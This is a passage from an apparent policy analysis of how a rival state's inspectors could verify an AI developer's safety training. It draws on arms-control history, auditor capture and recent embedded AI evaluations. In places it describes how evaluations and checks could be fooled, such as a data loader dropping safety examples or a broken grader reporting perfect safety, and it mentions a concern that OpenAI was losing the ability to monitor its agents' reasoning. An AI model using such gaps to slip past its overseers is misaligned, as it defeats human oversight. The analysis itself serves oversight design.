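Access became much worse in 2025. An IAEA report from November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, recounts the events. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and then withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and inspectors returned to several sites that the attacks had not hit, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors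 resume work in Iran*. On 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

Another war broke out in February 2026. That September, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the level needed for a bomb. By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. A deputy foreign minister said Iran wouldn't admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met.

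The IAEA can't rule out that Iran diverted the uranium, but it hasn't concluded that Iran did. B could be in the same position if a crisis kept its inspectors away for a single weekend.

### American spies and UNSCOM

Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM's inspectors included American spies. In late 1997 it expelled the Americans on the teams, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the other inspectors in response. Russia negotiated the inspectors' return a week later. The accusation was partly true, though Iraq had an obvious motive for making it.

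In January 1999, American officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. In March, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas intercepted Iraqi military communications, and the United States had not told UNSCOM about them.

UNSCOM had made itself vulnerable to this by relying on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. With their help, it also ran its own eavesdropping operation to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. Outsiders could hardly distinguish UNSCOM's work from American spying.

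These stories gave Iraq and its supporters on the Security Council a strong argument against letting UNSCOM return. They didn't end the inspections, because UNSCOM had already left Iraq when they appeared, and Iraq had stopped cooperating months earlier. In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return.

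B's inspectors might be honest and still bring in a listening device, because B's intelligence service could hide one in their equipment without telling them. A would therefore have to check the equipment as carefully as the inspectors themselves.

### What an inspector could take home

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a model's owner may want to hide. B would be interested in most of it, and in the developer's security arrangements.

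| Secret | What B could gain | How it could leave | What B's checks need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | On a disk or over a network | A fingerprint |
| Architecture and training methods | Cheaper or better training | In someone's memory | Code and settings for the safety stage |
| Training data | Examples that are expensive to produce | Mostly as copied files | The agreed safety data |
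| Safeguards | Ways around them | In someone's memory | Filter settings during the tests |
| Security arrangements | A route for a later theft | In someone's memory | Access to the machines being checked |

Methods can be very valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including new architectures, halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. METR (2026) classes information about architectures and training processes as more sensitive than access to unreleased models.

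Arms inspections can protect some secrets by simple means. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that the other side's inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

A training method is harder to hide from an inspector, who may have to read the file that contains it. Both states would already know the agreed safety method, but A's developer might run it with code that also contains the developer's most valuable techniques. A could reduce this risk by putting the safety stage in a separate program, but this would be difficult if the developer mixed safety examples with other training.

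A method is also easy to carry. A 10-kilobyte settings file is 200 million times smaller than a two-terabyte checkpoint, and the important line in it might fit into one sentence. Guards can search an inspector for a disk, but they have no way to detect or erase a sentence the inspector has memorized.

The inspector may leak information unintentionally. For example, a friend at one of B's developers might ask whether an idea is worth trying, and the inspector's hesitation could reveal that A's developer has tried it. METR's confidentiality policy emphasizes leaks in conversation. It warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information, and it lists bets on public prediction markets among the easy ways to leak information by mistake.

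A might tolerate some of this, because methods lose value as others rediscover them, and a developer's own engineers take them to new jobs. One remembered sentence may also be useless to someone without months of practical experience. But A would presumably mind much more if the knowledge went to a rival state.

### Managed access

Managed access lets the host hide things that inspectors don't need to see, as long as it can still answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* gives states this right at ordinary chemical plants. The convention's detailed rules let a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the pipes when the computers are logged off, but inspectors at an AI developer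 would have almost nothing left to inspect, so A and B would need different arrangements.

Escorts would be the easiest measure to agree on. Both the IAEA agreement and the Chemical Weapons Convention let officials accompany inspectors, provided the officials don't delay them. India's National Authority CWC says that escorts are compulsory there and must observe everything the inspectors do. Under the convention, officials also sit in on interviews and can object to questions, although the inspectors can record a refusal in their report. An engineer who knew that someone had retrained a model on Sunday night would be unlikely to mention it with an official in the room.

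If the host country owned every device, foreign inspectors could take little information away, but they also couldn't trust a digital fingerprint that the host's computer had calculated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors bring approved equipment, which the host checks on arrival. The host of an AI inspection might agree to this if the equipment stayed on site afterwards.

Inspectors could read code and settings in a clean room, with no phones, cameras or network connection, and leave their notes in a safe. This would keep files from leaving, but inspectors could still remember what they read. The IAEA already accepts a similar arrangement for design information that a state considers especially sensitive, which it examines on the state's premises instead of taking a copy.

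If A doesn't want inspectors to remember a method, it has to keep them from reading it. A trusted computer could compare the settings with the agreement and display only "yes" or "no". Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty answers can distinguish between 2^20, or about a million, possibilities. An inspector who could choose the questions freely might therefore work out a secret setting to high precision. A and B would have to fix the list of questions in advance and limit how often an inspector could ask them.

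People from neutral countries could do the reading that a computer can't. They would have less reason to pass A's methods to B, but B would have to trust their judgement, and both states might suspect them of favouring the other. In challenge inspections, the convention lets the accusing state send an observer, from its own country or a third one, with the international team. A mixed team might therefore suit A and B. Neutral specialists would read the code, and B's inspectors would operate the fingerprinting device, which never shows them the code. B would still depend on the neutral specialists to notice a learning rate set too low.

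### Precautions against friendly evaluators

A would demand precautions at least as strict as those discussed for American evaluators at American companies. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

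B's inspectors would report to A's main competitor, so passing information to a rival would be part of their job. A would certainly want them watched. It would probably also want to keep them away from B's AI developers during the assignment and for some time afterwards.

A would watch its own staff too. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, and warns that the dismissals may discourage others from talking. In A, an employee who shared too much with a foreign inspector might face an espionage charge.

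Hackers also target inspectors. In March 2026, attackers found a server that a METR researcher had set up to run AI agents. A bug in AI-written software had disabled its login check. The attackers asked one of the agents for its access key to an AI company's public models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, other hackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. They seemed to want money and may also have been looking for access to frontier models. METR had accidentally left open a route into a database containing some output from non-public models, but it found no sign that the hackers had noticed.

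METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. As far as anyone knows, they were ordinary criminals, not intelligence agencies. If B's inspectorate held notes on how A trains its models, it would attract more capable attackers, and A could lose its secrets to a third country even if B kept every promise. This is a good reason to keep the notes in A's building.

### Hiding the tests from the host

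B also has to keep its test questions secret, both to prevent contamination and because questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons might reveal what B's government knows.

Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between *P*(A), the information A wants to hide, and *R*(B), the information B needs. The problem is mutual if *P*(B) and *R*(A) also overlap. Here, B needs to know which model it is testing and perhaps how A trained it. A may want to see B's questions to check that they stay within the agreed subjects and aren't designed to make the model reveal its training data.

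Commercial testing already has this problem, because an evaluator's questions pass through the developer's servers when the developer runs the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions instead of their fully secret set. Bucknall and colleagues also find that existing methods of outside evaluation rarely address the evaluator's privacy.

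If state B is testing state A's model, B could give A a fingerprint of the questions beforehand and reveal them after the test. A could then confirm that B hadn't changed them and complain if any were unfair. But B would have to write new questions for the next test, and the model would still receive each test's questions on a computer that A might be monitoring. A shared data centre that hid B's questions from A and A's weights from B would solve more of the problem, if the two states could build one.

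### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that these problems would make one another worse under a US-China agreement to monitor large training runs. His argument has six steps:

1. Each state needs to see enough to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.
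2. This is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a facility. One cluster of AI chips may serve researchers, customers, intelligence agencies and the military.
3. Better analysis catches more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data, including data collected years earlier.
4. The host therefore restricts the data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
5. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification.
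6. Stricter verification requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder. He supports the fifth step of his argument with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

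UNSCOM is good evidence for the first step, and the second step describes large AI data centres well. The third step is weaker because it depends on what inspectors collect. A fingerprint gives B strong evidence that two files match, but B can't recover the weights from it, however good its analysis. A series of fingerprints would still show how often A finishes a model. The fourth step also fails if the host withholds only information irrelevant to compliance.

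Daley bases his own proposals on a similar reply. He wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that it is designed to separate the answer about compliance from everything else and to let the host check what inspectors collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers this unproven against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test the methods jointly before they settle their negotiating positions. The scientists who did this for the later comprehensive test ban took two decades, and he thinks joint testing for AI would need much shorter cycles. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not break it.

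His argument is therefore less convincing for the hold points, where B mostly needs to know whether files match and steps are complete. It is much stronger for decoy runs, because B can rule those out only by accounting for all of A's chips. If A leaves its military clusters out of the accounts, B can't tell what they are training, and if A includes them, B learns how much computing power A's military has.

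## Inspectors' independence from the companies they inspect

A would fear that inspectors were too loyal to B. B has a different worry, which is that its inspectors might start protecting the developer. This is called capture: inspectors come to serve the organisation they inspect instead of the people who rely on their reports. It doesn't take a bribe, and it can happen by several routes:

- **Payment:** the host pays the inspector, who expects a harsh report to cost them the next contract.
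- **Access:** the inspector needs the host's cooperation to keep working, and softens a report to keep it.
- **Careers:** the inspector hopes for a job with the host.
- **Sympathy:** after years on site, the inspector likes the staff and comes to share their view of which problems matter.
- **Explanations:** the inspector can't check something alone and accepts what the staff say about it.

A rule that inspectors must declare their conflicts of interest won't catch everything. Inspectors who soften a report to keep a contract probably know they are doing it, but those who have grown fond of the company's staff may soften one without realizing it.

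### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

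1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew these back-checks would happen, but not where.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ), and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

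Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than their character. But the researchers changed several things together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the back-checks.

The back-checks at factories also had the advantage that a chimney usually emits much the same smoke a week later, so a second inspector could repeat the first inspector's measurement. At an AI developer, a second inspector could examine only the checkpoints and logs that the first had made sure the developer kept.

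### Davis-Besse, Boeing and PIP

The NRC's resident inspectors don't take money from the plants they inspect, and the agency limits how long they stay at one plant. They still missed one of the most serious problems at an American reactor since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held in the pressurised cooling water.

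Resident inspectors were on site while the hole grew. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have noticed the corrosion, but that its inspections gave it an inaccurate and incomplete picture. NRC staff knew of symptoms such as acid deposits and clogged air filters but didn't recognise how serious they were. The agency also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. It seems that the NRC trusted FirstEnergy's explanations too much and that gaps in expertise made this worse.

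The NRC's inspector general found a different problem higher up in the agency. In late 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that the agency did this largely to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. So even if B had excellent inspectors on site, their managers at home could still make bad decisions.

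The conflict of interest is clearer in Boeing's case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded that letting Boeing employees approve work for the FAA created inherent conflicts of interest that endangered passengers.

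The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered perceived undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour. If B saved on inspectors by letting A's safety staff sign off the hold points, it would be relying on the inspected company's own employees, as the FAA did with Boeing, but with a hostile government backing the company.

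The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. PIP hired and paid TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. The EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants inspected during that time. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before visits, and French government inspectors found it in 2010. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, much as purchase records exposed Iraq's growth media.

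TÜV Rheinland says the breast implant maker PIP deceived it, and courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent. It may have done no more than the rules required because PIP was paying it, or because the rules didn't require more. An inspector with no financial interest would probably also have missed the unapproved silicone on an announced visit, so independence alone wouldn't have been enough to detect it.

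### Who pays the AI evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

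Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned the possible conflict.

Financial auditors have had this problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. No such law covers AI evaluators. Nobody has shown that Accenture's other business has influenced its evaluation, but the published terms give outsiders little assurance that it hasn't.

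On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with AI developers and to accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture's business group seems to break the rule against other commercial business. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that might compete with Accenture for this work, but the rule is sensible and resembles the law for financial auditors.

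METR goes further than the letter in restricting its funding. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that getting free use and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of their employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

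METR could probably do without free computing credits. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and the credits it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack were worth about $400,000, or 0.6% of that. But donors can't give METR access to unreleased models. As long as companies can refuse that access, METR has a reason to stay on good terms with them, however it is funded.

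Small details of the evaluations show the companies' bargaining power. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR let Anthropic review and edit a summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce for its pilot but covers the computing costs. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This gives the inspected company a say in who counts as independent. However, Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Transluce will also publish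 which access requests OpenAI turned down.

Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the developer has the same kind of conflict as an inspector who might take a job there, but a much larger one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before taking a job that would create a conflict.

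### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also influence an investigation through its own staff. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers who had all publicly voiced concerns about AI risk.

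Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, said the company told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a letter that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

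OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found clear policy violations and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It didn't say what the breach was. It said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and still intended to bring in outside assessors. It brought them in that November.

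Outsiders can't settle which account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts OpenAI's version because of its record, but accepts that a company could have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private. Whichever account is right, staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may find it safest to say less to evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A and B would need the same rule in writing, because inspectors have to rely on official explanations if staff are afraid to talk to them.

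### Whether evaluation mainly serves the companies

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that evaluators test models for free while the companies decide what access they get and what happens afterwards. The companies can then point to outside scrutiny, even though no law makes them act on the findings. The campaigners also object that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. They add that people move between evaluators and developers, so both groups tend to worry about the same things.

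Defenders reply that any law on frontier AI will need people who can enforce it, and that evaluators are training those people now. They also say that it is hard to avoid people moving between AI companies and evaluators while so few have the skills, as with banks and their regulators. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the pace of AI development, described earlier, is some evidence against the claim that evaluators do what the companies want.

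The charge seems stronger about what happens after a report than about whether the reports are honest. An agreement between A and B would partly address this, since A's developer couldn't release a model until the inspector confirmed that the agreed steps had been taken. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators because he fears that those who depend on AI companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" their work. According to CNBC, California passed two laws in this direction in September 2026, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

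### Inspectors from a rival state

B's inspectors would be less exposed to several of these pressures. B would pay them, and it could forbid them to work for A's developer afterwards. The agreement would give them a right to enter, so the developer couldn't choose a friendlier evaluator next time. Some fear of losing access would remain, mostly in B's government, which might overlook a small violation to keep the inspections going.

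Sympathy for A's engineers and reliance on their explanations would be harder to prevent. An inspector who spends three years in a foreign city, and most of each day with these engineers, may come to like them and would also need them to explain unfamiliar code.

The more unusual danger is pressure from B's own government. A government that wants to leave the agreement, or to justify a faster programme of its own, would like its inspectors to find a violation. Hans Blix complained in 2003 that American officials had pressed his inspectors, who worked for the UN, to use more damning language about Iraq. B's inspectors would work directly for the government pressing them.

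Governments can also prefer not to know. From 1985, American law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this despite growing evidence of a bomb programme, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm Afghan fighters against Soviet troops. Bush stopped in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. B might likewise overlook a mismatch in the week before a summit.

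Mechanical criteria limit both kinds of bias, but bias can still easily affect whether an inspector treats a missing log as an accident and how hard they press for an explanation.

### Rotation, pooled funding and back-checks

Rotating inspectors mainly guards against their sympathy for the company. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, and fewer when the factory paid for the audit. This wasn't an experiment, so other differences between the audits may explain part of the pattern. EU rules for medical devices generally stop a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, a much stricter limit than the NRC's seven years.

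Rotation also reduces expertise, since new inspectors at an AI developer may need months to learn its code. B could limit this loss by replacing its inspectors one at a time. With two inspectors on staggered three-year terms, a new one would arrive every 18 months and could question what the other had come to accept.

Pooled funding would help most with evaluators like Accenture. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Pooled funding matters less for B's inspectors, because B pays them anyway. But if A and B hired neutral specialists to read code, either state could threaten to withhold its half of the funding after an unwelcome report, so both should pay several years in advance.

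Back-checks are probably the most useful of these remedies for A and B, because they can expose an inspector who invents violations as well as one who overlooks real ones. A second team, ideally from a neutral country, would re-examine a random sample of hold points without seeing the first inspector's conclusions. B could then reward inspectors for agreeing with the second team, and never for the number of violations they found.

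Suppose the second team rechecks 20% of hold points and always notices a false report. An inspector who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8^10), but one who falsifies a single report has only a 20% chance. One false report may be all A needs, so the second team should recheck every release and sample only the routine steps. Even then, it can recheck only what someone recorded. If an inspector ignored an engineer's warning about Sunday night and left it out of the notes, the second team would find nothing wrong with the file.

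## The supply of qualified inspectors

Inspectors need to be competent as well as independent. An inspector with no ties to the developer can still miss a violation they don't understand, as NRC staff did when they saw the acid deposits at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But most people who know how to train frontier models work for the companies that train them.

### What an inspector needs to know

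The hardest skill to teach is probably reading the training code. Programs that load training data often skip examples above a certain length to save memory. Suppose A's program skips examples longer than 4,000 tokens, and most of the agreed safety examples exceed that limit. The run would still complete the agreed number of steps using the few shorter examples, and every fingerprint would match. B's inspector would have to spot the problem in the code before releasing the first hold point.

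The inspector also has to judge the training setup. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. A moderate penalty keeps training stable, but a very strong one leaves the model almost unchanged. The right strength depends on the model and the other settings, so people mostly learn to judge it by running experiments.

Experience also helps inspectors notice missing records. Large runs crash, and a crash usually leaves an error message, a record of the restart and messages between colleagues. Someone who has managed such runs would be suspicious of records that show a month on 10,000 chips without a crash, whereas a beginner might find them reassuring.

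The agreed tests can also go wrong in ways that look like success. If someone formats the questions incorrectly, the model may answer with nonsense, and a grader that looks for dangerous instructions will find none and give the model a perfect safety score.

METR looks for similar skills in its researchers. In its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, it asks for people who reliably notice subtle flaws in a method and know how frontier machine-learning research tends to succeed or fail. In an older hiring post, METR described a shortage of people with substantial machine-learning experience as the main bottleneck in its work testing whether AI can do AI research.

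Few people outside the developers have this experience because frontier training is expensive and the companies keep their methods secret. University researchers know the general techniques, and companies that release open models publish some details. But a researcher who has trained only small models may not know what normally goes wrong in a large run.

### Evaluators, regulators and developers

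Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relayed a report in September 2026 that METR had around 35 employees. According to CNBC, it had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. They were already busy, and METR's *Updates* (2026) lists eight reviews or tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, risk reports and monitoring systems between March and early November. Apollo Research probably has a few dozen people.

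The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy officials. The office pays METR for technical help, so adding up these organisations' staff would overstate the amount of independent expertise.

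The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it.

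CAISSI also has trouble keeping people. It has lost staff and has no permanent director, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. At the end of September, none of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was hiring.

Arms control inspectorates are small compared with the largest AI developers, which each employ thousands of people. The IAEA has roughly 300 inspectors, and the OPCW had roughly 200 when it was monitoring the destruction of large stockpiles. But both agencies could recruit from the nuclear and chemical industries and from armed forces, which employ far more people with relevant experience than frontier AI does.

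Governments also pay much less than developers. In May 2026, OpenAI advertised a safety research job at $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. Most offers at Britain's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). The top of that range is well below the bottom of OpenAI's. IFP's estimate for the American center assumes a salary of about $195,000.

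METR has offered pay of up to $503,000, which is competitive with what OpenAI advertises, though developers often give staff shares as well. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was a lack of talent, not money. Higher pay would help B, but probably wouldn't be enough.

### How many inspectors B would need

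After METR sent six people to Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. B's inspectors would have a narrower task than METR's, but B might want them on site day and night.

An illustrative estimate needs five assumptions:

- The agreement covers four developers in A, each with one site.
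- Two inspectors are on duty at each site at all times, so that neither has to be trusted alone.
- Each inspector works 40 hours a week for 40 weeks a year. Leave, illness, training and travel take up the other 12 weeks.
- After three years abroad, inspectors spend a year at home to retrain, so B employs four people for every three posted abroad.
- Each developer puts six models a year through the agreed safety stage, and each model takes 12 weeks of a specialist's time, mainly to read code and check tests.

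Twelve weeks is a guess, but it falls within the range of METR's recent work. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks.

Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year. If each inspector works 1,600 hours a year, that requires 10.95 inspectors, or 14.6 once the year at home is included. The six models add 72 weeks of specialist work, equivalent to another 1.8 people. B therefore needs 16.4 people per developer, or about 66 for all four.

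| Change to the assumptions | Inspectors and specialists |
|---|---|
| None | 66 |
| Pair on duty 40 hours a week and on call the rest of the time | 21 |
| One inspector on duty instead of two | 36 |
| No year at home | 51 |
| 45 working weeks a year instead of 40 | 58 |
| 12 models per developer instead of six | 73 |
| Two sites per developer instead of one | 124 |
| Eight developers instead of four | 131 |
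| Eight developers, two sites each, 12 models each | 262 |

Most of the staff are needed to maintain a continuous presence, so doubling the number of models adds only seven people. The IAEA needs far fewer people per facility because most of its inspectors visit facilities rather than being stationed there.

B could save the most by keeping its inspectors on call at night. If a hold can last up to four hours, an inspector who lives nearby has time to drive to the site. B would lose the chance to notice something odd overnight, but occasional night visits, like those the NRC's residents make, would recover some of that. For the hold points alone, employing 21 people is probably a better use of money than employing 66.

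Money isn't the main obstacle, even for the larger team. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year and allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. B's team of 66, plus eight support staff, would cost about $26 million a year, plus housing, travel and equipment. That is more than twice CAISSI's annual allocation but small for a government that considers the agreement important.

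Finding the experts is harder. If one inspector in each pair has to understand training code, B needs about 29 such people for the sites, plus the seven specialists. That makes about 36, more than the 25 technical staff METR lists. The experts would also have to be willing to live in a rival state, where the police might suspect them of spying. A would need its own team to inspect B's developers.

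### New demand at home

Domestic law is creating more work for the same people. California is setting up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI safety, alongside its registry of auditors. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar systems. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

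A registry doesn't produce qualified auditors. If five companies each wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 30 people in total. Two members of Congress have introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes licensed verification organisations. Transformer describes another draft bill that would put the American center in charge of licensing auditors and require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor. The center would then need staff to inspect the auditors.

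Evaluators are already short of time. In July, some told Axios that they had only days to test a model where they once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Some evaluators also want outside testing during training instead of just before release. This would bring their work closer to what B wants, but each model would take more of their time.

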